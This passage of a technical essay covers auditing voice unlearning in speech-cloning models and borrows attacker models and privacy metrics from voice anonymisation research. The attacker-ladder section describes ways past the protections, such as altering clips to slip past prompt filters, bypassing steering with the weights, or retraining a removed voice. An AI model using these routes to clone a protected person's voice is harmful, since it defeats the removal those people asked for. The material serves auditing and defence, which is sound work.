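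With one forget speaker from the training data, the unmodified model scored 0.88 for that person. TGP and EGP each lowered the score to 0.77, leaving retained speakers at 0.85 and 0.88 and forget WER at 3.0% or less. Since 0.77 is below the verifier's 0.86 threshold for a match, a developer could present it as success. But when the researchers replaced the prompt with another person's, the score fell to 0.63, a fair estimate of how a different voice scores on this verifier. TGP and EGP had lowered the score by less than half as much.

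Adding the triplet loss to EGP lowered the forget speakers' similarity score to 0.48, while retained speakers stayed at 0.87. A real stranger's voice scores well above 0.48, so the result should make an auditor suspicious. Forget WER rose from 2.72% to 7.86%, and an automatic rating of naturalness fell from 4.27 to 3.38 out of 5. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suspect that the loss pushes the style representation outside the range of natural voices, giving the decoder an input it was never trained to handle. The effect was stronger for a forget speaker from outside the training data, with a similarity score of 0.44, a WER of 9.15% and a naturalness rating of 2.29. Part of the low similarity probably comes from this distortion. Some people who want their voice removed may not mind distorted speech, but a developer who promised clear speech in another voice has not delivered it.

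The style encoder and the decoder are unchanged. Someone with the weights may be able to skip the retrained module by passing the encoder's output straight to the decoder, or put the old module back, since the original StyleTTS2 is public. The paper leaves voice-recovery attempts to future work.

### Leaving the weights alone

Lee and colleagues call their method TruS. It works on F5-TTS, an open cloning model, and changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it runs. First the developer feeds in recordings from 30 retained speakers and averages their activations at every layer $\ell$ and generation step $t$. This average, $P^{(\ell,t)}$, stands for a generic speaker. When a prompt comes from someone who has opted out, the software takes the activations $X^{(\ell,t)}$ and finds the direction in which they differ from the average:

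$$S^{(\ell,t)}=\frac{X^{(\ell,t)}-P^{(\ell,t)}}{\lVert X^{(\ell,t)}-P^{(\ell,t)}\rVert}$$

It then subtracts the part of the activations that lies along this direction:

$$\bar{X}^{(\ell,t)}=X^{(\ell,t)}-\alpha\,\big(X^{(\ell,t)}\cdot S^{(\ell,t)}\big)\,S^{(\ell,t)}$$

With the strength $\alpha$ at 1.2, the subtraction overshoots and leaves that component slightly reversed. The software subtracts only at the layers and steps where the speaker differs most from the average. It needs one recording of the person and no training, whereas rebuilding TGU on the same model took Lee and colleagues 430 hours on two graphics processors.

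For ten speakers from the training data, TruS lowered SIM from 0.657 to 0.477 and barely changed WER, at 3.25% against 3.36%. For ten speakers outside the training data, SIM fell by the same amount, but WER rose from 2.03% to 3.26%. The 0.477 result comes from a favourable setting, in which 30 retained speakers were averaged. With 10 the figure was 0.535, and with 50 it was 0.525. Lee and colleagues appear to have chosen 30 using the same speakers they report on. On acted emotional speech, SIM fell from 0.217 to 0.131, but the unmodified model barely cloned those voices.

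Lee and colleagues copied the retained SIM of 0.678 from the unmodified model, reasoning that steering runs only for people who have opted out. This is correct if the software always identifies the speaker correctly. A real service has to identify speakers from stored embeddings, and errors would leave some opted-out voices untouched and distort some retained ones. The reported scores do not include such errors.

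Lertpetchpun and colleagues' filter, which replaces the prompt, lowered similarity to 0.63 for retained and forget speakers alike when its threshold was 0.86. The AUC between the two groups was 0.50, so the filter had not distinguished them at all. It still did very well on the other usual measures, with a WER of about 2.5% for both groups and a naturalness rating of 4.29, because the model was speaking normally in someone else's voice. A developer who reported only forget similarity, WER and naturalness would appear to have solved the problem, even though most customers would be getting the wrong voice.

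A single match triggered a replacement, so each extra recording of the person made it more likely that a stranger would match by accident. Raising the threshold would reduce accidental matches with retained speakers but let through more prompts from the person who asked for protection. An auditor should ask for both error rates at the threshold the service uses.

Companies already use blocking of this kind. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* describes a safeguard that restricts clones resembling prominent public figures, and the company's *an update on our preparation for elections*, from around the 2024 elections, reports that hundreds of politicians and celebrities were blocked. A hosted service can enforce such a block because customers never receive the model. Lertpetchpun and colleagues point out that once a developer publishes the weights, users can bypass both filters and steering.

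### Why teacher-guided unlearning did worse on another model

TGU has the best results of any retraining method on Voicebox, but Lee and colleagues did not get comparable results when they rebuilt it on F5-TTS using the code released by TGU's inventors. All three tests below used ten speakers whose voices the model was meant to forget.

| Model and training data | Forget SIM | Retained SIM |
|---|---|---|
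| Voicebox, LibriHeavy (Kim and colleagues) | 0.708 → 0.169 | 0.649 → 0.631 |
| Voicebox, LibriTTS (Kim and colleagues) | 0.503 → 0.184 | 0.610 → 0.548 |
| F5-TTS, Emilia (Lee and colleagues) | 0.657 → 0.510 | 0.678 → 0.549 |

TGU lowered forget SIM on F5-TTS by 0.147, but it also lowered retained SIM by 0.129, so most of the drop in forget SIM looks like a general loss of cloning ability. Ordinary fine-tuning on the other speakers lowered retained SIM only to 0.654, so extra training alone doesn't explain the loss. The forget and retained groups come from different collections, which makes comparing the two drops imprecise, but the comparison gives little sign that TGU was selective on this model.

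Kim and colleagues used a verifier based on WavLM, while Lee and colleagues used ECAPA-TDNN, which may give strangers higher scores. This difference can't be the main reason, because SGU scored 0.106 on F5-TTS with the same verifier, far below 0.510. SGU didn't really succeed there, though, since it also cut retained SIM to 0.290. Too little training also seems an unlikely reason after 430 hours, given how early forget SIM dropped on Voicebox.

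The difference between the models is a more likely explanation. TGU works only if the teacher produces clear and varied voices without a prompt, and F5-TTS may do this less well than Voicebox. The training data may also matter. LibriHeavy consists of audiobooks, in which each reader sounds much the same throughout. Emilia is more diverse, so one person's recordings may vary more and be harder to suppress together. Neither paper tests these possibilities.

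It may also be due to tuning. Researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than a rival's, and settings that suit Voicebox may not suit F5-TTS. Settings can matter a lot even on Voicebox. For SGU with one forget speaker, Kim and colleagues reported a retained SIM of 0.586, but Kim, Kang and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later got 0.479. The later paper's TGU scores are probably from the same run as the earlier one-speaker results, not a separate replication, because they match to the last digit on all four measures.

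After TGP, which adapts TGU to StyleTTS2, the forget speaker still scored 0.77, while a different voice would score about 0.63. The strong results come from TGU's inventors on Voicebox, and the two weaker ones come from other groups on other models. Because the model and the research group changed together, we can't tell from these results which matters more. Either way, a published score for TGU is no evidence about a different model, so the developer has to give the auditor results from the model it actually runs.

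### What happens when more people ask

A service that offers to remove voices will receive more than one request, and published results differ on how well the methods handle multiple speakers. Kim and colleagues measured a forget SIM for TGU of 0.164 with one speaker, 0.159 with three and 0.169 with ten, while retained SIM stayed at about 0.63. SGU's retained SIM fell from 0.586 to 0.523 over the same range. The comparison may favor the ten-speaker group, because the appendix gives 10,000 training steps for this experiment, but the ten-speaker scores are identical to those from the main experiment, which used 145,000.

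Lertpetchpun and colleagues went up to 100 speakers from the training data, and suppression weakened sharply.

| Method on StyleTTS2 | Forget similarity for 1, 15 and 100 speakers | AUC for 1, 15 and 100 speakers |
|---|---|---|
| TGP | 0.77, 0.72, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.66, 0.53 |
| EGP | 0.77, 0.74, 0.81 | 0.79, 0.77, 0.57 |
| EGP with triplet loss | 0.48, 0.71, 0.72 | 0.95, 0.76, 0.64 |
| Filter given the correct identities | 0.63, 0.63, 0.64 | 0.90, 0.91, 0.91 |

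Similarity alone would not show much of this. TGP's forget score barely changed between 1 and 100 speakers, but its retained score fell from 0.85 to 0.79, leaving the two groups almost indistinguishable. With the triplet loss, the forget score for 100 speakers was still 0.72, while the retained score had dropped to 0.78 and the retained speakers' WER had risen to 3.67%.

The researchers' explanation is crowding. As the forget set grows, its members' representations overlap, so moving the output away from one forgotten voice can move it towards another. They devised a score called FSSIM to detect this. The filter in the last row kept an AUC of about 0.9 however many people were on the list, which supports the idea that retraining is the bottleneck. But the researchers told that filter who was speaking. A real one would have to identify the speaker itself, and it would have more voices to confuse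 as the list grew.

Nobody has published a comparable test with thousands of requests. A result for one person is weak evidence about a service that has removed hundreds, so an auditor should test the model after all removals to date and include some of the people who were removed first.

### Matching tests to methods

Every method needs SIM and WER for both forget and retained speakers. The table lists the further tests that each one's weaknesses call for.

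| Method | What it leaves in place | Tests it most needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | An untargeted loss of quality, often with some of the voice remaining | Compare the drop in SIM for forget and retained speakers; check WER for both |
| Divergence maximisation | A model that may answer with noise | Transcribe and listen to the same clips that produced the low SIM |
| SGU | Clear speech, but weaker cloning for everyone | Test many retained speakers, including some who sound like the forget speaker |
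| TGU | The general ability to produce voices, and possibly the original teacher | Vary the generation settings; try to retrain the voice back in; retest after later requests; check what happened to the teacher |
| TGP and EGP | An unchanged style encoder and decoder | Compare with a real stranger's score; bypass or swap the diffusion module; test the whole forget set |
| EGP with triplet loss | The same, plus possible distortion | The tests for TGP and EGP, with WER, naturalness and a listening test on forget speakers' prompts |
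| TruS | All the original weights | Measure how often the software misidentifies speakers; confirm who can run the model without steering |
| Prompt filter | The whole original model | Measure false and missed matches at the working threshold; try noisy, edited and very short prompts; look for routes around the filter |

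## Choosing how much the attacker knows

Each of these tests assumes an attacker with particular recordings, software and skills. A prompt filter may stop a user who uploads a clean clip but fail against one who knows how the filter matches voices, so an auditor has to decide which attackers the protection must withstand before interpreting a pass. Voice anonymisation researchers have faced the same decision since 2019, and more than once found that a method had looked strong only because the test used a weak attacker.

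Voice anonymisation alters a recording so that the words stay clear but the speaker is hard to identify, usually by converting the speech into another voice, real or artificial. A call centre might do this before sending recordings to an outside company for analysis. Researchers test it by assuming that a user publishes anonymised recordings and an attacker, who has other recordings of known people, tries to identify which of those people spoke in the published ones. The attacker scores each pair of recordings with a speaker verifier, so a high EER means good protection.

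### Four kinds of attacker

In *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers*, Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues (2019) pointed out that all earlier studies had assumed an attacker who did not know the recordings had been altered. Protection tested only against such an attacker may depend entirely on keeping the method secret, which security specialists have long rejected as "security by obscurity". An attacker could learn the method from the software on a user's device or from published code. Srivastava and colleagues therefore defined attackers by what they know, and later work settled on four types.

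| Attacker | Knowledge | Own recordings of the person | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Does not know about the anonymisation | Leaves them as they are | Trained on ordinary speech |
| Lazy-informed | Has the anonymisation system, but not the settings chosen for each recording | Runs them through the system | Trained on ordinary speech |
| Semi-informed | The same | Runs them through the system | Retrained on speech from the system |
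| Informed | Has the system and the exact settings | Runs them through the system with the same settings | Retrained on speech from the system |

Unlike the lazy-informed attacker, the semi-informed attacker retrains the verifier. An ordinary verifier relies on features of natural voices, many of which the anonymiser replaces. The semi-informed attacker runs a public collection of speaker-labelled speech through the anonymiser and trains a new verifier to recognise the original speakers from the output. The new verifier learns to use whatever identifying features remain after anonymisation. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) describes this as learning, to some extent, to invert the anonymisation. It calls the semi-informed attacker the most realistic of the four. It considers the informed attacker possibly unrealistic, because few attackers could learn which target voice the software picked for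 each recording.

Names for attackers vary across papers. *Design Choices for X-vector Based Speaker Anonymization* (2020) uses "Semi-Ignorant" for an attacker who anonymises their own recordings without knowing the user's settings, which is close to the lazy-informed attacker. Anyone reading that a method "resists informed attackers" should check whether the researchers retrained the verifier.

### One system under successive attackers

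Srivastava and colleagues tested their attackers on 29 audiobook readers, with 438 recordings for the attacker to learn from and 1,496 anonymised ones to identify. One of the anonymisers was a neural network that separates the speaker from the content of speech and substitutes another speaker. It could assign a new target voice to every recording or one permanent target voice to each person. On unaltered speech, the equal error rate (EER) was 4.61% for a verifier based on i-vectors (a statistical summary of a voice) and 4.31% for one based on x-vectors (a neural summary).

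| Attacker | New voice each time, i-vectors | New voice each time, x-vectors | Permanent voice, i-vectors | Permanent voice, x-vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 49.85% | 30.59% | 47.74% | 32.20% |
| Semi-informed | 10.53% | 5.42% | 43.93% | 43.03% |
| Informed | 11.03% | 5.52% | 0.20% | 0.20% |

With the retrained x-vector verifier, the software gave an EER of 5.42%, about one point above unaltered speech, yet a developer who reported only the top left figure could say that it hides voices almost perfectly. The conversion damaged the words more than the speaker's identity. A speech recogniser trained on the converted recordings had a WER of 115.1%, so it made more errors than there were words. Knowing the exact target voices gave the informed attacker no further advantage, because retraining had already exposed the verifier to each speaker in many different voices.

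With permanent voices, the software appears to resist the semi-informed attacker, who has to guess the person's target voice and usually guesses wrong. With x-vectors, this attacker had a higher error rate than the ignorant one (43.03% against 32.20%). But someone who owns the anonymiser can still use the simpler attack, so the protection is no better than 32.20%. The organisers of the VoicePrivacy Challenges, a series of public competitions in anonymisation, likewise define the level of privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025, *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*).

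Almost all of the protection from the permanent voices comes from keeping the assignments secret. When the attacker knows them, the EER is 0.20%, far lower than for unaltered speech, probably because each person's assigned voice identifies them.

An auditor can test a system without relying on such a secret. Champion, Jouvet and Larcher (2021) did this in *Evaluating X-vector-based Speaker Anonymization under White-box Assessment* by converting every recording, including the attacker's, to the same target voice. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, and with only one possible target, the attacker also knew which voice had been used. They repeated the test for each of 40 target voices, retraining the verifier each time. The average EER was 11.6% for women and 10.6% for men, compared with 7.66% and 1.11% for the original speech. They found that the system had removed no speaker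 information for half of the test speakers.

### Stronger attackers, lower scores

The first VoicePrivacy Challenge, in 2020, used the ignorant, lazy-informed and semi-informed attackers. Srivastava and colleagues had left the lazy-informed attacker out of their results because its EER in preliminary tests was much higher than that of an attacker who retrained the verifier.

For the second challenge, the organisers kept only the semi-informed attacker. Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, called it the strongest attack model known. They also strengthened it by training its verifier on speech that changes voice with every recording, which worked better than training on speech with a fixed voice per speaker. Two attackers with the same knowledge can therefore differ in strength because of how they train their verifiers.

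The 2024 challenge kept this attacker and asked anonymisers to preserve emotion as well as words. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that six submitted systems reached an EER of 40% or more, which put them in the highest of four privacy categories. The strongest, at 49.5%, transcribed the recording and had a text-to-speech model read out the transcript, so it kept little of the original except the words and lost most of the emotion. The organisers had warned in advance, in a footnote to *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024), that a badly trained verifier can inflate the EER and give "a false sense of privacy".

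The organisers then held a competition for attackers. They chose seven anonymisers from the 2024 challenge, three of them baselines that they had supplied themselves and four of them entries from the 40% category. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan*, list what each team received:

- the anonymised recordings to identify
- recordings of the known speakers, both original and anonymised
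- a training set of 921 speakers, both original and anonymised
- a written description of each anonymiser, and its code where available

The baseline was the attacker from the 2024 challenge, a standard speaker verifier (ECAPA-TDNN) trained on each system's anonymised speech. The seven systems had equal error rates between 27.32% and 42.75% against it.

Eleven teams submitted 55 sets of results. The best attackers lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, depending on the anonymiser, a relative cut of 25% to 44%. An anonymiser with an EER just above 40% could therefore drop to the low or middle 20s. One team had the best attack on six of the seven anonymisers. It used a fairly routine technique, adapting a verifier already trained on ordinary speech to the anonymised recordings. Tomashenko and colleagues conclude that the challenge had overestimated the protection, though the best anonymisers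 still kept the EER above 25%.

Tomashenko and colleagues (2026) attribute the inflated scores partly to attackers that generalised poorly. The official attacker had a fixed design and untuned settings, and was trained only on the supplied data. It also used standard spectral features, while other studies have identified speakers after anonymisation from the length of their speech sounds and their timing. Stronger attacks also changed the ranking of the anonymisers, so the weak attacker had been unreliable even for comparing systems.

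The fourth challenge began in March 2026 with a stronger official attacker. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, describes a verifier trained first on about 9,000 hours of speech converted from one voice to another, then on the output of the anonymiser under test. The plan keeps four of the 2024 baselines, and the table compares the two attackers on three of them.

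| Recordings | EER, 2024 attacker | EER, 2026 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 4.59% | 3.91% |
| Baseline B3 | 27.32% | 16.85% |
| Baseline B4 | 30.26% | 14.33% |
| Baseline B5 | 34.34% | 21.28% |

The organisers say these baselines are unchanged since 2024, yet each of the three lost more than a third of its measured protection, and B4 fell from second place among them to last. Some of the drop may be due to a change in the test, because the 2026 figures include male-female pairs, which may be easier to tell apart. Even so, a score from an old attacker goes out of date, so auditors should record on an unlearning certificate which attacker they used and when.

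The 2026 plan also reports that one multilingual baseline had EERs of 45.7% to 47.3% in French, Spanish and German but only 22.7% in English. The anonymiser may work better in those three languages, or the attacker may be worse at them because it was trained on converted speech from English audiobooks. Someone auditing the removal of a Spanish speaker's voice with a verifier trained mostly on English could mistake the verifier's weakness in Spanish for successful removal.

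### The risk to one person

An EER is an average over many pairs of recordings, but people who ask for their voices to be removed want to know their own results. The average can differ between groups. One system in the 2024 challenge, for example, had an EER of 34% for women and 20% for men. Differences between individuals were harder to study because the challenge's test set contains only 40 speakers.

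*A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (Dufour, Magron and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,949 speakers from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by volunteers. It tests all 18 combinations of two anonymisers (B3 and B5), three semi-informed attackers and three amounts of speech (one, three or five anonymised recordings of the person). In each combination, the attacker tried to pick the right person out of pools of 21 to 22,024 known speakers. Each speaker's linkability was the share of 55 attempts that succeeded.

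Linkability rose sharply with the amount of speech. With one recording, it was close to 0 for most speakers. With five, the attacker identified most speakers correctly in all 55 attempts. In most configurations, the attacker never identified one large group of speakers and nearly always identified another, which suggests that some voices are naturally easy to identify and others hard.

But the members of these groups changed from one configuration to the next. Dufour and colleagues called speakers easy to link if they scored in roughly the top quarter of a configuration. Only five people were easy to link in all 18 configurations, while 86.9% were easy to link in at least one. Even if each configuration's list were a random quarter of the speakers, more than 99% of speakers would appear on at least one list, but nobody would appear on all 18. The five therefore suggest that some voices are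 more exposed than others in general. Another 166 people were hard to link in every configuration.

To find out what moved people between groups, the researchers changed one factor at a time and measured how much the lists overlapped, from 0 (nobody in common) to 1 (identical). For the easy speakers, the overlap averaged about 0.39 when they changed the attacker and about 0.29 when they changed the anonymiser. Changing the amount of speech had about as much effect as changing the anonymiser. A person's risk therefore can't be judged from their voice alone, because it also depends on the combination of attacker, anonymiser and amount of speech.

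This means a developer making a promise to one person, such as Gayanne Potter, can't test a few hundred other speakers and tell her that her result will be close to the average. Nor can the developer classify her voice as low-risk once and assume that holds for every later version of the model. The test has to use her own recordings and more than one attacker, on the system the company runs. It should also give each attacker as much of her speech as a real one could collect, which may be hours for a professional voiceover artist. A truthful promise would be narrower than "your voice is safe" and would name the attackers, the amount of speech and the version of the model.

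Dufour and colleagues studied anonymised recordings, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for unlearned cloning models. Individual differences probably appear there too, since both kinds of test depend on how a verifier represents a particular voice.

### An attacker ladder for unlearning

The same approach works for a model that is supposed to have forgotten someone. Here the attacker wants to make the model produce that person's voice, or to find out whether the person was in the training data or asked to be removed. Four levels of attacker knowledge cover most situations.

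| Attacker | What they hold | What they can try |
|---|---|---|
| Public clips only | Recordings of the person and ordinary access to the service | Use the clips as prompts and keep the closest output |
| Knows the removal method | The same, plus a description of the method or its code | Design prompts to get past it; practise on a similar open model |
| Holds the original model | A copy from before the removal | Clone the voice with the old copy; compare the two models |
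| Holds the weights | The files of the unlearned model | Switch off filters and steering, change settings, bypass components, train it further |

The attacker with public clips most resembles the ignorant attacker. The published SIM scores for teacher-guided unlearning (TGU) and TruS roughly measure protection against this attacker, because the researchers used ordinary prompts and scored the output with standard verifiers. A developer whose model fails this test has not suppressed the voice in any useful sense.

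An attacker who knows the method can look for its weak points. If the service uses a prompt filter, they can add noise to a clip or change its pitch until the filter no longer matches it, then check whether the model still clones the voice. Against TGU, they can look for prompts that still carry the voice but don't trigger the altered response. They can also prepare as the semi-informed attacker does, by using the method to remove some people whose recordings they have from an open model. They then train a verifier on what the model generates from those people's prompts, so that it can identify whose prompt produced each output. If the verifier succeeds on people who were not in its training data, the supposedly random replacement voice still carries information about the speaker.

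Srivastava and colleagues' permanent voices illustrate the risk at this level. A service might replace each blocked person's voice with its own fixed substitute, which would be simple to run and sound consistent. But anyone who learned the assignments could tell from the output whose voice the user had asked for. Tests of any published method should assume an attacker with at least this much knowledge. TGU's code is public, so a developer who uses it can't count on attackers not knowing how it works.

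Anyone who has the original model can still clone the voice, whatever suppression method is applied to the new one. An auditor can only find out who might have a copy. For a hosted service, that may be a few employees and whoever manages the backups, while for an open model it is everyone who downloaded it. An attacker with both models can also find out who asked to be removed, which someone who made the request privately might mind as much as the cloning. The attacker runs clips of many people through both models and looks for those whose output has changed. This would probably work well with TGU on Voicebox, which changed the output sharply for forget speakers and barely for others.

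White-box assessment assumes an attacker who has the weights and can bypass filters and steering. Retrained weights may still offer some protection, but measuring how much requires trying to bring the voice back. An auditor with the weights could also use Champion and colleagues' idea of removing the secret. They could fix the text and the random noise behind TGU's replacement voice, change only the forget speaker's prompt, and check whether the output changes. Any consistent difference would have to come from the prompt.

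These levels are not strictly ordered. A former customer may hold the original model but not the unlearned one, while someone who downloads only the newest release has only the unlearned one. So the auditor should list what a plausible attacker could hold in each case instead of picking one level and assuming it includes everything below it. The auditor may also need more access than the attacker, for instance to check whether an attack failed because of the protection or because of a bad setting.

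The attacker's level of knowledge also has to match the claim. Kim and colleagues' retrained Voicebox meets the claim of influence removal even against an attacker who has its weights, but it fails the claim of suppression against an attacker who has a few seconds of public audio. A hosted model behind a good filter may meet the claim of suppression but fail the claim of influence removal. Saying that a model resists an informed attacker therefore means little unless the developer also states what the attacker was trying to do.

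### Where the comparison breaks down

Anonymisation hides who is speaking in an existing recording, while unlearning changes a model that generates new speech. An attacker on anonymised speech is trying to identify an unknown speaker, whereas someone attacking an unlearned cloning model usually knows whose voice they want to reproduce.

This changes what a retrained verifier's results can prove. Suppose the verifier can match an output to the forget speaker whose prompt produced it, but every listener hears a stranger. In anonymisation that would be a complete failure, because the attacker has identified the speaker. A cloning model would have leaked who supplied the prompt, which could matter to that person, but it still would not have imitated their voice. Measuring suppression requires a verifier whose scores match human judgments of what sounds like the person. The retrained verifier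 is more useful for detecting traces that listeners miss.

The number of attempts differs as well. A person who publishes five anonymised recordings gives the attacker five to work with. A cloning model will generate as many outputs as the attacker can pay for, and the attacker needs only one good imitation. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

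$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a prompt that fails once may keep failing, but an attacker can vary the clip, the text and the settings. A low average SIM is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems, and an auditor should also look at the most similar outputs.

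An attacker can also avoid the unlearned model altogether. Someone with three seconds of a voice can clone it using a different model that was never subject to a removal request, whereas someone trying to identify an anonymous speaker has to work with the recordings that person published. No level on the ladder covers the use of another model, because it involves no attack on the audited one. The audit can establish only how useful the audited model still is to an attacker.

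Finally, a published recording stays the same while attackers improve, but a developer can change a hosted model. The developer can fix a weakness that an auditor finds, but can also undo the protection by accident. When Kim, Kang and colleagues used TGU to remove a second speaker, the model could again reproduce the first speaker's voice. Even the weakest attacker on the ladder could then have cloned it.

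## Choosing scores that reveal a remaining voice

Whichever attacker an auditor assumes, the test produces hundreds or thousands of similarity scores, and reducing them to a few figures can hide a remaining voice. If two in every hundred outputs are good clones, the average score still looks like a stranger's, but an attacker can generate a hundred outputs and keep the best two.

The right score also depends on the claim. A claim of voice suppression needs a score that shows whether an output sounds like the person. Other scores show whether the output reveals whose prompt the model received. Neither kind can support a claim of influence removal, since even a retrained model can clone the person's voice.

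### Linkability

An EER describes a verifier at a single threshold. In *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems*, Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure that uses the whole range of scores. They designed it for protected records of irises, faces and other biometrics, where an attacker tries to tell whether two records belong to the same person. Voice researchers have since adopted it.

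The calculation starts from the likelihood ratio, which compares how often same-speaker pairs and different-speaker pairs receive a given score $s$:

$$LR(s)=\frac{p(s\mid \text{same})}{p(s\mid \text{different})}$$

Let $\omega$ be the odds, before anyone looks at the score, that a pair comes from one speaker. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that it does:

$$p(\text{same}\mid s)=\frac{\omega\,LR(s)}{1+\omega\,LR(s)}$$

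The local linkability $D(s)$ is this probability minus the probability of different speakers. If the difference is negative, the attacker has no reason to link the two recordings, and $D(s)$ is zero:

$$D(s)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\omega\,LR(s)-1}{\omega\,LR(s)+1}\right)$$

The linkability of the whole system is the average of $D(s)$ over same-speaker pairs:

$$D_{sys}=\int p(s\mid \text{same})\,D(s)\,ds$$

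Suppose a verifier sorts pairs into four score bins, and a pair is equally likely to come from one speaker or two ($\omega=1$).

| Score bin | Same-speaker share | Different-speaker share | Likelihood ratio | Local linkability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
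| Highest | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

Linkability is 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30. A threshold in the middle rejects 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 of the same-speaker pairs and accepts 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 of the different-speaker pairs, so the EER is 30%. The AUC is 0.75, counting ties as half. Linkability and the EER have the same value here by coincidence.

Swapping the two columns of shares makes same-speaker pairs tend to score lower than different-speaker pairs. The EER becomes 70% and the AUC 0.25, which a developer might present as better than perfect forgetting. Linkability is still 0.30, because an attacker can learn as much from unusually low scores as from high ones. This could happen with an unlearned model. For example, encoder-guided poisoning with a triplet loss made outputs less similar to the forget speaker than a stranger's voice would be, and that distance could reveal that the person had asked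 to be removed. High linkability is therefore evidence of a trace, but not necessarily of the person's voice.

Linkability also depends on the prior odds of a match, $\omega$. If the attacker searches $N$ known people for one match, $\omega$ is $1/(N-1)$. In the example, five candidates are enough to reduce linkability to zero, because odds of one to four cancel the highest likelihood ratio. The attacker still learns something, since a score in the top bin makes a match much more likely than before. Gomez-Barrero and colleagues recommend equal odds when the true odds are unknown, because this is the worst case for privacy. An auditor who uses other odds should report them.

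A linkability figure also depends on how the attacker compares recordings. Gomez-Barrero and colleagues tried four ways of comparing protected face records. The system's own comparison gave 0.07, two others gave 0.08 and 0.06, and one that first partly reconstructed the original records gave 0.25. They took the highest figure as the system's linkability. An untested comparison might give a higher figure still, so a measured score is only a lower bound on how much information leaks.

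Only a mathematical proof could set an upper limit on how much of a voice remains, and for speech the proofs are still weak. *Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization* (Shamsabadi, Vauquier and colleagues, 2022) adds noise to the features from which its system rebuilds speech. It proves that any output is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely for one input recording as for another. But most of the noise protects 10-millisecond frames one at a time, and the frames' $\varepsilon$ values add up. With $\varepsilon=1$ per frame, a typical recording of 743 frames has a total above 740, which rules out almost nothing. The measured protection was much better than this guarantee, with an EER of 30%, compared with 15% for the same system without the noise.

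### How the measures compare

Maouche, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Study of Speech Anonymization Metrics*, compared linkability with the EER and with a third measure, $C_{llr}^{min}$, which covers all thresholds at once. It is based on a cost that grows as the verifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer:

$$C_{llr}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\underset{\text{same}}{\text{mean}}\ \log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{1}{LR}\Big)+\underset{\text{different}}{\text{mean}}\ \log_2\big(1+LR\big)\right]$$

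The "min" means that the calculation first converts the scores into the best likelihood ratios it can without changing their order. The result runs from 0, when the scores separate the groups perfectly, to 1, when they are no use. It is 0.85 for the four-bin example. Swapping the columns raises it to 1, because the calculation can't treat a higher score as evidence against a match.

The EER can stay the same while the attacker's ability to tell speakers apart changes. Maouche and colleagues constructed three sets of eight scores that differed only in which of the top three scores came from same-speaker pairs. The EER was 25% for every set, but $C_{llr}^{min}$ ranged from 0.50 to 0.65.

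They also simulated a case in which $C_{llr}^{min}$ itself is misleading. An anonymiser converts each of speaker A's recordings at random into one of two very different voices, and all of speaker B's into a voice halfway between them. Two recordings of A sound either almost identical or very different, while a recording of A and one of B always score in the middle. No single threshold separates same-speaker from different-speaker pairs, so $C_{llr}^{min}$ is 0.81, which suggests good privacy. But an attacker who treats both extremes as a match will almost always be right, and linkability is 0.99. A cloning service that gave each blocked person a short list of substitute voices could produce the same pattern.

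On real speech, the measures largely agreed. Maouche and colleagues tested 72 combinations of anonymiser, target voice, attacker and scoring method, and in nearly all of them same-speaker pairs scored higher on average than different-speaker pairs. They still recommend linkability because they expect future anonymisers to produce patterns that a simple threshold would miss. The need is more immediate in unlearning, where some methods already push the output away from one person's voice.

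An auditor can also average linkability over one person's pairs to get a figure for that person, as Champion and colleagues did to find the half of their speakers whom the anonymiser had not protected. In their results for women, the rise in EER from 7.66% to 11.6% corresponded to a fall in linkability from 0.90 to 0.74.

In small tests, however, linkability tends to come out too high. Researchers usually estimate the two distributions with histograms, and with few scores, some bins will contain only same-speaker pairs by chance and so count as perfectly linkable. An auditor can estimate the size of the error by shuffling the same-speaker and different-speaker labels and repeating the calculation, which should give a figure near zero if the estimate is unbiased.

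### The size of the crowd

Some researchers use "linkability" for a different measure. *Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization* (Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the chance that an attacker who compares an anonymised voice with a pool of known speakers ranks the right person first. Dufour and colleagues used the word in a similar sense. A certificate that reports "linkability of 0.3" should therefore include the formula.

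This second measure depends heavily on pool size. Vauquier and colleagues tested one anonymiser against an attacker who had retrained a verifier on its output. With one recording per person, the attacker picked the right speaker 77% of the time from a pool of 20, and 21% of the time from a pool of 10,000. The EER stayed between roughly 10% and 20% in both cases, because it is calculated from single pairs and doesn't depend on pool size. With 30 recordings per person, the attacker's success rate rose as high as 96%.

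They also measure "singling out", the chance that an attacker can write a rule that matches exactly one person in a dataset, even without knowing who it is. Guessing already works surprisingly often. If a rule matches each of $N$ people independently with probability $1/N$, the chance of exactly one match is

$$N\cdot\frac{1}{N}\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)^{N-1}\approx e^{-1}\approx 37\%$$

so only a rate clearly above 37% is evidence of a leak.

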